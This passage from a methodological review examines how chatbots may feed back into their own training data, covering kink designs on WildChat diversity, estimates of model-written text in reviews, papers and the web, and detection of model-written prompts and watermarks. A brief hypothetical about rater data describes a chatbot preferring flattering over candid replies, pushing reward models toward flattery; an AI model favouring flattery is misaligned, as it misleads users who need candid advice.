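Here $J$ is the jump, $\alpha_1$ is the slope before the update, and $\alpha_2$ lets the slope differ afterwards. A regression kink design looks for a change in slope instead. It makes the two lines meet at the update:

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 (t-T) + K (t-T) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$K$ is the change in slope. A jump suits an effect that appears at once, for example if the new model's first reply invites personal questions, while a kink suits an effect that builds up as users learn.

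Both designs assume that everything else changes smoothly at the update. For a jump, this means the level would have continued without a break under the old model. A kink requires the stricter assumption that the slope would also have continued without a break. For example, a school term that starts in the same week may not shift the level overnight, but it can easily change the slope.

Economists developed the kink design for policies that themselves have a kink. Ganong and Jäger (2017), in *A Permutation Test for the Regression Kink Design*, give the example of unemployment benefits that rise with previous income up to a cap. Economists estimate the effect of benefits by dividing the change in the outcome's slope at the cap by the change in the benefits' slope. A model switch has no such change in slope to divide by, because users have the old model one day and the new one the next, so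 a kink in their queries shows only that the trend's slope changed.

Trends can also bend when no policy or model has changed. Suppose a share grows by 1 point a month at first, and its growth slows steadily to zero over ten months. A straight line has a slope of about 0.75 points a month through the first five months and about 0.25 through the last five. An update halfway through would appear to have cut growth by half a point a month. Ganong and Jäger simulated data based on studies of unemployment benefits in Austria and Sweden, with this kind of curvature but no kink. With a common straight-line method, 37–38% of tests showed a significant kink, when only 5% should have.

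A narrow window reduces the problem, since almost any curve looks straight over a few days. Diebold's blog post *regression discontinuity and event* (2017) says that a break is comparatively easy to attribute to an event if the data allow narrow windows, as with financial prices recorded at short intervals. With wide windows, the analyst has to model everything else that happened. A large provider has enough traffic to look for a jump within hours of an update. But a change in slope takes weeks to show, so a kink design usually needs wide windows, which make attribution hard.

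### Diversity in WildChat conversations

Qiu and colleagues used kinks to look for a feedback loop in WildChat. According to their lock-in hypothesis, a chatbot learns its users' beliefs, repeats them with an air of authority, and learns them again in a stronger form, until the population settles on beliefs that may be false.

In their mathematical model, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which pools everyone's estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own, so they count their measurements twice, and the AI then learns the result. Let $\lambda_1$ be the AI's trust in each person and $\lambda_2$ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The threshold is

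$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

Everyone converges on the truth up to this value, but above it the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is exactly at the threshold. The product plays a similar role to the loop strength $ab$ in paired training. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust each source less in a larger group, and that fact-checking works against lock-in.

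For evidence from real use, they took 837,989 WildChat conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They removed 97,809 that shared their first 75 characters with more than 75 others, because most of these came from software that used the site as a free API. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change", and an algorithm arranged 5.4 million concepts into a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad clusters near the root. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts that another model judged most related to morality, politics or religion.

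The main measure is lineage diversity. For a collection $C$ of concepts in a tree $\mathcal{T}$,

$$D(C;\mathcal{T}) = \frac{\log|\mathcal{T}| - \log E\!\left[\,|\mathcal{T}| \,/\, |\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|\,\right]}{\log|\mathcal{T}|}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are concepts drawn at random from $C$, $\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}$ is the smallest branch that contains both, and the vertical bars count concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, $D$ is 1 if random pairs have only the root in common, 0.5 if every pair meets in a branch of 1,000 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

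Three version switches had enough data around them: two for GPT-3.5 Turbo (to versions 0613 and 0125) and one for GPT-4 (to 0125-preview). The researchers used the dates when WildChat switched, which were usually later than OpenAI's release dates. The trend in the main measure of diversity turned downward at all three dates (p < 0.05 for each).

Over the whole year, however, the diversity of value-laden concepts rose among GPT-3.5 conversations and fell only among GPT-4 conversations. A downward kink means only that the slope of the trend decreased, which can happen without the "sudden but sustained drops" that Qiu and colleagues describe after new releases. For example, if diversity grew by 3 units a month before the first switch, by 2 after it and by 1 after the second, both kinks would be negative even though diversity never fell.

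The researchers also ran regressions on the most active 1% of users. These estimate how a user's diversity changes with each additional version update, controlling for the user's identity, the date, language, how far the user was through their own period of activity, and other factors. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant:

| Diversity measure | Users | p-value |
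|---|---|---|
| Lineage diversity, all conversations | 197 | 0.50 |
| Lineage diversity, templated traffic removed | 272 | 0.35 |
| Lineage diversity, value-laden concepts (main measure) | 181 | 0.07 |
| Depth diversity (how high in the tree pairs of concepts meet) | 272 | 0.98 |
| Topic entropy (how evenly concepts spread over topics) | 227 | 0.035 |
| Jaccard distance (how little pairs of conversations overlap in topic) | 227 | 0.030 |

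Neither of the two results would pass a Bonferroni correction for six tests, which sets the threshold at about 0.008. The six negative signs are also weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the measures overlap and draw on many of the same conversations.

### Other reasons for the trend to turn

With only three dates, all three kinks would point down by chance one time in eight, even if upward and downward kinks were equally likely and independent. They may not be independent, because two of the three versions have version numbers dated 25 January 2024, and a single event early that year could have affected both. The US presidential primaries began that month and may have concentrated political conversations on a few names. The third version is dated June 2023, when students in many countries begin their summer holidays.

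In reply to this objection, Qiu and colleagues argue that a sudden loss of users to a competitor such as Anthropic is unlikely, because competitors' launches did not coincide with these updates. The updates were also new versions of existing models and attracted less attention than a launch. This argument doesn't cover holidays, elections or curvature.

The result also depends on the measure. For the second GPT-3.5 switch, only two of six measures showed a significant downturn, and topic entropy turned upward (p = 0.06). The researchers call the evidence from that switch ambiguous. Qiu and colleagues say in a workshop abstract that observations of diversity loss in ChatGPT usage data prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, the tests partly reuse the data that suggested the hypothesis, which makes their p-values too small.

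Lineage diversity is sensitive to repetition because the formula averages the ratio before taking the logarithm. Suppose one concept in a tree of a million makes up 5% of mentions, and all other pairs meet only at the root. $D$ is then 0.43. If the concept's share doubles to 10%, $D$ falls to 0.33, even though the other 90% of mentions are as varied as before. A few heavy users or one news story could produce such a change. Automated traffic clearly mattered in WildChat, where diversity across all concepts in GPT-3.5 conversations fell over the year when the researchers kept the templated messages and rose when they removed them. Messages from scripts that escaped the 75-character filter would still be in the data.

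Serial correlation makes ordinary p-values too small as well. If today's diversity is high, tomorrow's probably will be too, since many of the same people are still discussing the same things. With a correlation of $\rho$ between one day and the next that fades steadily over longer gaps, the variance of an average over many days grows by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the factor is 9, and 180 days of data carry as much information as 20 independent ones.

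A placebo test can address both curvature and serial correlation. Ganong and Jäger propose a permutation test that compares the real kink with estimates at many places where no policy changed. A year of daily WildChat data would allow about 240 dates with two months of data on either side, although some would fall close to real model switches. The test requires the date of the update to be unrelated to the shape of the trend, which is plausible for a site that follows OpenAI's release schedule. It also missed a true kink 73% of the time in one of Ganong and Jäger's two simulated settings, though it always detected the kink in the other.

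A model update can also attract people who want to try the new version. Qiu and colleagues argue that their regressions on active users rule this out, because they control for user identity and look for a sustained effect. Controlling for identity does help with newcomers, but the regressions average over the whole period after an update, so a short burst of unusual use still affects the result. If users' diversity dropped by 6 units for one month and then recovered, comparing the six months after the update with the months before it would show a fall of 1 unit.

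The labels may have changed when the chatbot's model did. The language model that listed users' concepts read the chatbot's replies in the same pass, and it was instructed to list concepts related to a user's messages as well as those the user mentioned. If a new version of the chatbot answers questions about abortion with more history and less theology, the list of "user" concepts could therefore change even though users type the same questions. The list also doesn't record what anyone believes, because two people who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate mention the same concept.

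Even a real break would show only that the model changed the data. A loop also requires that OpenAI trained the new version on data that the old one had changed. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on WildChat's traffic, but argue that this doesn't matter as long as that traffic resembles the use of GPT in general. WildChat's many requests for Midjourney prompts make the resemblance doubtful. If the traffic were identical, a new version could still narrow the range of topics people discuss for reasons unrelated to user data. For example, if developers train it to decline questions about an election, people may stop bringing up politics.

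The researchers call the kinks early evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They call for randomised trials, which they think AI companies are well placed to run because they control their chatbots and hold longer records of each user. Outsiders could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen participants. A holdout cohort kept on the old version would test the WildChat result directly. If the trend turned downward in that group too, the new version could not be the main cause.

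### The jump in image requests

The April 2025 spike in ChatGPT's image requests, after the launch of new image-generation features, is a clearer case. Chatterji and colleagues found that the spike then shrank, but the share of messages involving images and other media stayed above its old level until the data ended in late June. An unrelated event is unlikely to have caused a spike just after the launch in the same kind of request the new features handle. Part of the spike may have come from people who joined to make images, which OpenAI could check by repeating the analysis on accounts that existed before the launch.

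The published chart would be a poor basis for measuring the jump, because each point is an average over the previous 28 days. If the true share jumped from 3% to 10% overnight and stayed there (invented numbers), the chart would show it climbing by a quarter of a point a day for four weeks. An analyst needs the daily values to tell a sudden jump from a gradual rise.

To separate a spike that fades from a lasting change, the analyst can add two terms to the smooth trend $f(t)$:

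$$y_t = f(t) + D_t\left(L + S e^{-(t-T)/\tau}\right)$$

$L$ is the lasting change, $S$ is the part that fades, and $\tau$ sets how quickly it fades. Suppose image requests rise from 3% to 10% at the launch and settle at 7%, so $L$ is 4 points and $S$ is 3. A regression discontinuity with a very narrow window measures the total, 7 points, which overstates the lasting change. If $\tau$ is two weeks, the share is still 8.1% after two weeks and reaches about 7.1% after eight. The analyst therefore has to wait about eight weeks to estimate $L$, and other causes can change the traffic in that time.

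A fading spike can also produce a false result in a test for kinks. If people try many new kinds of requests in the week after an update and then go back to their usual ones, diversity jumps and then falls to its old level. The slope after the update is negative, so the test shows a downturn although nothing lasting has changed. This could have happened in WildChat, and plotting the daily values around each switch would help show whether it did.

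A spike's effect on the next model depends on when the developer collects the training data. In the invented example, image requests make up about 8.9% of messages in the first two weeks after the launch, but 7.2% over the first six months. A developer who trains only on the first two weeks would prepare the next model for somewhat more image requests than users send after the temporary part of the spike fades.

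A jump in one category lowers the shares of the others on the same day, even if people use them as often as before. Measuring each category in messages per user instead of shares avoids these false breaks.

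## Model-generated text in published writing and web data

Developers train language models mainly on public text, and people now write some of that text with language models. A chatbot can therefore change its successors' training data outside its own chat logs. For example, a user might publish a press release that the chatbot wrote, and a later model might train on that page. Researchers estimate the model-generated share, which is the fraction of a body of text that language models wrote or substantially rewrote.

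### Why a share is easier to estimate than one document's origin

Suppose the word "intricate" appears in 2% of peer reviews written by people and 20% of those written by a model, while "unclear" appears in 40% of the human reviews and 10% of the model's. These numbers are invented, and the two words occur independently. A model wrote 250 of a journal's 1,000 reviews, but the editor doesn't know how many it wrote.

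| Words in the review | If a person wrote it | If a model wrote it | Reviews in the journal's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8% | 2% | 11 |
| Only "intricate" | 1.2% | 18% | 54 |
| Only "unclear" | 39.2% | 8% | 314 |
| Neither | 58.8% | 72% | 621 |

The editor can infer little about who wrote any one review. People wrote 9 of the 54 reviews that contain "intricate" but not the other word, so accusing all 54 reviewers of using a model would be wrong in nine cases. Neither word appears in 180 reviews by the model and 441 by people, so the editor can't use these words to tell those reviews apart.

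The editor can still estimate the share from the counts. If nobody had used a model, about 12 reviews would contain only "intricate", not 54. The estimate's standard error is about 3.4 percentage points with 1,000 reviews and about a third of a point with 100,000. More reviews reduce only chance error. If the model uses "intricate" in 10% of its reviews, not the assumed 20%, the estimate will be wrong however many reviews the editor has.

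### The mixture method

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, turned this idea into a method and applied it to peer reviews at machine-learning conferences. They used reviews from before ChatGPT's release as the human text. To produce the model text, they gave a language model the papers and the reviewing instructions and had it write reviews. They counted how often each adjective appeared in each collection, leaving out technical terms.

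Write $\hat{p}(t)$ for the share of human sentences that contain adjective $t$. The probability that a person writes a sentence $x$ with a particular set of adjectives is approximately

$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} \hat{p}(t) \prod_{t \notin x} (1 - \hat{p}(t))$$

and $Q(x)$ is the same product with the model's frequencies. This treats adjectives as independent of each other, which real sentences don't quite satisfy. If a model wrote a share $\alpha$ of the sentences, each sentence has probability $(1-\alpha)P(x) + \alpha Q(x)$. The estimate is the $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the one that maximises

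$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big)$$

For the two-word table, with each review treated as one unit, this function peaks at exactly 25%. The journal's counts would be about 7,000 times less likely if the share were 40% than if it were 25%, and about 250,000 times less likely if it were 10%.

Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing human and model-written reviews in known proportions, from 0% to 25% model text. The estimates were off by less than 1.8 percentage points for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference whose earlier reviews had supplied the human frequencies. The error stayed below 2.4 points for CoRL, a robotics conference whose reviews had not been used to develop the method. The best detector that classified texts individually had errors of 6.2 and 11.2 points on the same kinds of test.

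In real reviews, a model had substantially modified an estimated 10.6% of sentences at ICLR 2024 and 16.9% at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. The estimated share did not rise significantly in reviews for the Nature family of journals. The estimate for ICLR 2023, whose reviews predate ChatGPT, was 1.6% when it should have been zero.

The validation is easier than real use because the researchers wrote the prompts for the model text, though the method was also accurate on text from a different prompt. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two studies that measured models' word frequencies by prompting them and got shares of 35% and 18% for the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024. The choice of prompts and models can therefore matter far more than an error of 2 points suggests.

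### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea of excess mortality, which compares deaths in a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed, they extrapolated each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to 2024 and compared the result with the actual frequency. They used no model-written reference text.

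The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than projected, and "delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. Excess words had also surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, but almost all of those related to subject matter, such as "respiratory". The excess words in 2024 were almost all style words, mostly verbs and adjectives, which a new research topic would not explain.

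To estimate the share of abstracts that models had processed, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a list of markers. A list of 291 rarer words gave a surplus of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate list of ten common words gave 13.4. They concluded that the share was at least 13.5% in 2024.

The surplus is a lower bound for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Let $h$ be the share of abstracts that would contain a marker word if nobody used a model, $m$ the share of model-processed abstracts that contain one, and $f$ the share that actually does. Then $f = (1-\alpha)h + \alpha m$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives

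$$\alpha = \frac{f-h}{m-h} \;\ge\; \frac{f-h}{1-h} \;\ge\; f-h$$

because $m$ can't exceed 1. The surplus $f-h$ misses the model-processed abstracts that contain no marker word. It also misses those that would have contained one anyway.

The middle expression, which Holzwarth and colleagues use, corrects for the second omission. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in their data contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33%. The surplus of 17 percentage points gives a tighter bound of 0.17/0.67, or 25%. They then chose marker lists so broad that nearly every model-processed text should contain at least one marker. With $m$ close to 1, the bound becomes an estimate, which in simulations came within 2 percentage points of the true value.

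They applied this to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers. In December 2025, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of model-assisted writing. The second figure includes papers in which a model rewrote only one paragraph. For random 255-word passages from the papers, the estimate was 40%. This is a better guide to what a later model would learn from, because training depends on how much of the text is model-assisted, not on how many papers contain some.

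### Reviews, press releases and complaints

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on reviews from 2021 and imitations by a DeepSeek model, then applied it unchanged to reviews from later years. It flagged 2 of 1,937 ICLR reviews from 2022 and 392 of 1,961 (20%) from 2025. It also flagged 50 of 406 reviews (12%) from 2025 at the journal Nature Communications. The low count for 2022 suggests few false alarms. But the classifier learned from only one model's text, so it may miss reviews written by other models. Shen and Wang expect that it also misses reviews that people wrote and a model polished.

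Pangram Labs labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). The company sells AI detectors, so it benefits if people think the problem is large. *Sem-Detect* (2026) presents a competing detector and compares it with Pangram's on reviews of about 600 papers from that conference. Pangram's detector labelled 24% of these reviews as fully AI-generated and 32% as human text refined by a model, while Sem-Detect labelled 5% and 61% respectively. The detectors found roughly similar shares of reviews that involved a model at all (56% and 66%), but differed on how much of the writing it did.

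*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) also applies the mixture method, to consumer complaints, company press releases, LinkedIn job postings and United Nations press releases. Its word frequencies for human writing come mostly from 2021. To imitate how people use chatbots, the researchers had a language model condense real complaints into outlines and then expand the outlines into full complaints. They fitted a separate statistical model for each major category of job posting, which helps because a word that is ordinary in one kind of text may be a sign of a chatbot in another. The United Nations data end in September 2024, so the current share of model-generated text there could be quite different from the estimate.

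### Detectors applied to the web

Web pages vary too much in subject and style for a single list of marker words to work, so researchers have mostly run document detectors on large samples and counted the pages flagged as model-generated. These counts need the same correction for classifier errors as counts of advice requests.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) corrected for detector errors in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training, and kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Their main detector was an open model from Pangram. To estimate its false alarms, they ran it on pages archived before 2022, when almost no web text came from a model. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. To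 estimate how much model-written text it missed, they used collections of text known to be model-written.

An estimated 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and the same open detector but did not correct for its errors. Their result for English pages is less than a third as high:

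| English or all pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues | Bestvater and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English pages | 32.8% | 10% |
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

(The domain rows cover all languages in the first column and only English in the second.)

Correcting for the detector's errors explains little of the gap between 10% and 33%. The detector flagged about 1% of pages in Pew's samples from before ChatGPT. If it also catches 72% of model text, as it did on one of the English benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%. The detector would have to miss more than 70% of model text at Pew's settings for the corrected figure to reach 33%. The two teams also used different thresholds for flagging a page. Pew ran the detector on each page's full body text, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main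 text and dropped short pages, which removed 42% of the archive.

The share of pages containing model text is therefore much less certain than Visokay and colleagues' interval of 22.9–24.4% suggests. They added a second detector for English pages, but it was about as good as guessing on real web pages, so the estimate depends heavily on Pangram's detector. In other languages, that detector caught only 36% of model text in a test collection from 2023-era models. A cautious estimate might be that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain model text. Both studies show the steep rise and the same order of domains.

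New web pages contain much more model-generated text than old ones. In Pew Research Center's July 2026 sample, the detector flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10–15% of pages have a publication date, according to Pew's methodology, and those pages may not resemble the rest. Pew also cites a study of the Internet Archive that found AI-generated or AI-assisted text in 35% of newly published websites.

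### What makes the estimates go wrong

Word choice changes with newer models. *Beyond Via* (2026) found that models differ in which words they use unusually often, and that some often put "via" in the titles of papers. In the journal example, "intricate" appears in 6.5% of reviews. If reviewers switched to a newer model that uses the word in 11% of its reviews instead of 20%, the frequency would fall to 4.25%. An analyst who used that word alone and still assumed 20% would estimate a share of 12.5%, half the true share. Newly generated reference text helps, but the analyst has to guess which models people are using. If a model stops overusing some words, the excess-vocabulary bound remains valid but becomes looser.

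The methods also treat light editing differently. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in human reviews, their estimate barely rose. The excess-vocabulary method can count such text as model-assisted if the edit introduced a single marker word. Published estimates therefore differ partly because they count different things.

Translation is harder to classify. If a Korean researcher writes a paper in Korean and has a chatbot translate it, the findings and argument are the researcher's, but the English wording is the model's, and both methods respond to wording. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated a 2025 share of 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from elsewhere. Translation and language polishing probably explain much of this gap, but Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may also be better at noticing and deleting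 words that models overuse. A later model trained on translated papers would learn an earlier model's phrasing, but the claims it learned would mostly come from humans.

People may also pick up the vocabulary themselves. The best evidence comes from speech, because someone talking without a script is not reading out generated text. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found that words ChatGPT prefers became more common in speech, with a shift specific to the date of its launch. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted speech, with a significant increase for "surpass" but not for "delve". The study had no counterfactual, so ordinary language change could be responsible.

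When people adopt models' word choices in their own writing, the result looks the same as generated text. Suppose that people who never use a chatbot had started to write "these" more often after reading model text, and that by December 2025 they used it in 38% of abstracts instead of the projected 33%. The bound from that word would then be 19%, not 25%. People can also avoid words associated with models. In the 2024 study of speech, "delve" fell below its pre-ChatGPT level after the media had discussed it as a sign of AI. When editing text, later GPT versions also used it less than people did. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know whether adoption or avoidance has the stronger effect, but they believe that both effects are smaller and slower than that of direct editing by models.

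People's adoption of a model's vocabulary in their own writing matters for feedback loops even if it is small. This model-caused change would remain in the training data even if a developer used a perfect detector to delete every generated page, so the next model could still learn some of the old one's vocabulary.

### From the web to the training data

A quarter of web pages is not a quarter of a training set. Let $s$ be the model-generated share of the words on the web and $t$ the share in the training data. Let $k_m$ and $k_h$ be the average number of times the developer trains on each word of model text and human text, counting discarded words as zero. Then

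$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{k_m}{k_h}$$

If $s$ is 24%, $t$ is about 14% when the developer's choices favour human text by two to one, and about 39% when they favour model text by two to one.

Filtering could raise or lower the ratio. A filter against spam may remove many generated pages, while one that selects for clear, orderly prose may keep them over a person's hasty notes. Deduplication, which removes repeated text, would remove the extra copies of a product description that a model wrote once and 1,000 shops copied, but it might keep 1,000 descriptions that the model worded slightly differently for each shop.

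The share of model text in training data depends on how a developer weights sites, because model text is concentrated on obscure ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages on the most heavily linked sites contain model text, compared with 27.5% on the least linked. The two least linked groups of sites, which hold about 70% of pages, contributed almost four-fifths of the rise since December 2021. Using Kitagawa's decomposition, they found that nearly all of this contribution came from model text becoming more common within those groups, and little from the groups becoming a larger part of the web. A developer who trains several times on well-known sites, or who includes snapshots from 2019, will have a lower share of model text than the current web does. Developers also add model text on purpose, as Anthropic did with its artificial conversations about relationships, and no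 estimate for the web includes that text.

Outsiders would need to know $k_m$ and $k_h$ to calculate the share of model-generated text in a particular model's training data. AIAL's assessment of Anthropic's summaries found only high-level descriptions, which aren't detailed enough to determine these values. For an openly published training set, researchers could estimate the ratio between $k_m$ and $k_h$ by running the same detector on the raw pages and on the text kept for training.

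Even someone who knew the exact share of model-generated text could not tell from it whose models wrote the text. Word frequencies and the flags in the two web studies don't distinguish one company's output from another's, so a new Claude model may pick up habits from pages that people wrote with ChatGPT. To measure the effect on the next model, a developer could use paired training, giving one copy the flagged pages and the other human-written pages of the same length on the same subjects.

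## Model-generated text in user inputs and ratings

A provider's own logs also contain model-written text, both in messages that appear to come from users and in ratings that appear to be human opinions. If a developer trains on these logs, text that no user wrote can affect how the next model responds.

### Four ways in

Users sometimes paste a chatbot's earlier answers into new conversations. For example, someone who got advice last week about ending a lease may paste it in and ask for a shorter version. If the chatbot had asked how they felt about moving, a usage classifier may label the new request as personal because the pasted text includes that question. A developer that trains on the user's message as human text also teaches the next model the old model's phrasing.

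Users also ask one model to write a prompt for another, so the wording of their request comes from a model. If such prompts are longer and more precise than the ones people write themselves, training a model on many of them leaves it with fewer examples of short, vague requests. Model-written prompts could also partly explain why later WildChat prompts seemed more elaborate to Seegmiller and Preum.

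Programs send queries too, including agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps with little supervision. An agent looking for a flat might ask a chatbot 20 questions on behalf of one person. A developer that trains on all 20 gives that person's need 20 times the weight it would get from a single question. A repeated question may also be an automatic retry, which a satisfaction classifier could misclassify as a complaint.

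Paid raters may ask a chatbot which reply is better. Suppose 60% of people prefer a candid reply about a business plan to a flattering one, but a chatbot picks the candid reply only 20% of the time. If 30% of raters submit the chatbot's choice and the rest submit their own, the candid reply gets 48% of the votes, and the reward model learns to favour flattery. If the raters used the provider's own chatbot, the provider receives that chatbot's choices recorded as human judgements.

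### Why detectors struggle with prompts

A detector combines many weak clues, and a short prompt contains few of them. Suppose a detector's scores for human and model text are four standard deviations apart at 400 words. If each word adds independent evidence, the gap shrinks with the square root of the length, to one standard deviation at 25 words. With a threshold that flags 1% of human texts, the share of model texts it catches at $n$ words is

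$$\Phi\left(4\sqrt{n/400} - 2.33\right)$$

which is 95% at 400 words but only 9% at 25.

If a model wrote 50,000 of a million 25-word prompts, the detector flags about 4,600 of those and 9,500 human prompts, so two-thirds of its flags are wrong. The correction for classifier errors still recovers the true share of 5% if the assumed error rates are exact. If the detector actually flags 1.5% of human prompts instead of the assumed 1%, the corrected estimate is about 11%.

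Real detectors have missed longer texts than this. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had ChatGPT write ten summaries of about 100 words each, and the commercial detector GPTZero recognised six as model-generated.

Many prompts also mix human and model-written text. For example, a user may type 20 words above a 300-word draft that a model has polished. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk et al., 2026) reviews detection research and reports that detectors trained on purely human and purely model-written text do poorly on such mixtures.

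Quoted passages cause a different error. If a user pastes a colleague's model-written email and asks what it means, the detector may correctly flag the email, even though a person asked the question. A provider could avoid judging single prompts by estimating the share of model-written text in the whole collection, as researchers do for published writing. But it would need realistic samples of the prompts that people get other models to write.

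### Checking inputs against past outputs

A provider can look for pasted answers without a detector because it has a record of what its chatbot wrote. It can split each reply into overlapping sequences of, say, 12 words and convert each sequence into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same words. It then stores the numbers, converts each new user message in the same way, and counts the matches.

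A 200-word reply contains 189 overlapping 12-word sequences. If the user changes one word in the middle before pasting it back, 12 sequences no longer match, but the other 177 still do. Changing every tenth word would remove every match. Shorter sequences still match after heavier editing, but they can also match by accident, since many people write phrases like "I don't know what to do about".

Some matches are misleading because the chatbot's reply consists mostly of the user's own words, as when it corrects the spelling in an essay. The provider should therefore ignore sequences that the user typed first. The method also finds only text from the provider's own models, so Anthropic can't use it to recognise an answer pasted from ChatGPT.

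To identify requests from programs and agents, the provider can record what sent each request. A message typed on the website, a call from a customer's software and a call from an agent would each get a different label. If every agent call also includes the identifier of the human request that started it, an analyst can count the 20 questions about flats as one task.

This is harder when another company's agent uses the website through a person's account. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) tested browser agents from Claude, Gemini and Perplexity on online surveys. The agents' behaviour varied, but they often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys that were not meant for them. A provider could also ask agents to identify themselves, but it would miss any that didn't.

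### Repeated prompts in public chat logs

Outsiders usually can't see these identifiers, but they can search public logs for prompts that repeat the same template, which probably come from programs. The share of conversations removed depends heavily on the matching rule. Qiu and colleagues' filter for shared openings removed about 12% of WildChat conversations. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, removed 62% of 777,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a free chat service in 2023. However, they treated prompts as automated if they shared their first or last 25 characters, which is the length of "Can you explain to me how", so the filter probably removed many human prompts.

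Counting users gives a much lower share. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compared hashed 120-character windows of text across each WildChat user's messages and flagged 5,777 users as scripted, about 6% of those it examined. These users could account for a much larger share of conversations.

Automated use seems to have grown in later WildChat data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* examined a larger release that runs to July 2025 and found huge spikes in daily conversations, caused by identical templates for tasks such as translation, so it excluded data from September 2024 on from its main analysis. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) removed exact duplicates and conversations already in the first WildChat release, then filtered the remaining English conversations for repeated seven-word sequences. Only 24% of conversations remained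 (247,830 of 1,016,665).

These shares are a poor guide to the shares on ChatGPT or Claude. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected its data by offering free access to OpenAI's models, which attracts people who would otherwise pay to use the API.

A developer can limit repeated prompts instead of deleting every repeat. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how well models explain their own behaviour, kept at most five WildChat prompts from any group with the same first 100 characters. This keeps examples of each use while preventing one script from dominating the data.

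Repetition is weak evidence of who wrote a prompt. A person may have written the template that a script sends 10,000 times, and an agent that words every query differently would pass all these filters. The figures are therefore not estimates of agent traffic or of the share of prompts that a model wrote.

### Testing for a watermark

A statistical watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, describe a common version. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of one), a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random "green" list containing a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. The model then slightly favours green tokens. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If $S$ of $N$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

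$$z = \frac{S - \gamma N}{\sqrt{N\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, an unwatermarked text should have about 25 green tokens in 100. A 100-token text with 50 green tokens has a $z$ of 5.8, and fewer than one in ten million unwatermarked texts of that length would have at least that many. But a 12-token prompt with six green tokens has a $z$ of only 2, and about one in 18 unwatermarked prompts of that length would have at least that many. Watermarks therefore work well for detecting long pasted answers but not short prompts. Heavy rewording also makes them harder to detect.

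A watermark identifies whose model wrote a text, which a general detector does not, but only someone with the key can read it. Google announced in May 2024 that it was watermarking text generated in its Gemini app. Another company would need Google's help to find that text in its own chatbot logs.

Watermarked text can also leave traces in a model that trains on it. Sander and colleagues had a version of Llama 2 write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, both with and without a watermark. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 model on different mixtures of the two. To look for traces, they fed the trained model other watermarked text and checked whether it tended to predict green tokens.

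A test for whether a model was trained on watermarked text gave a p-value below 0.00001 when 5% of the training data was watermarked, even though the test used none of the training texts. This required access to the model's internal predictions. With access only to the model's written replies, about 10% of the data had to be watermarked. If the watermark's owner had kept the texts it supplied for training, 1% was enough with either kind of access.

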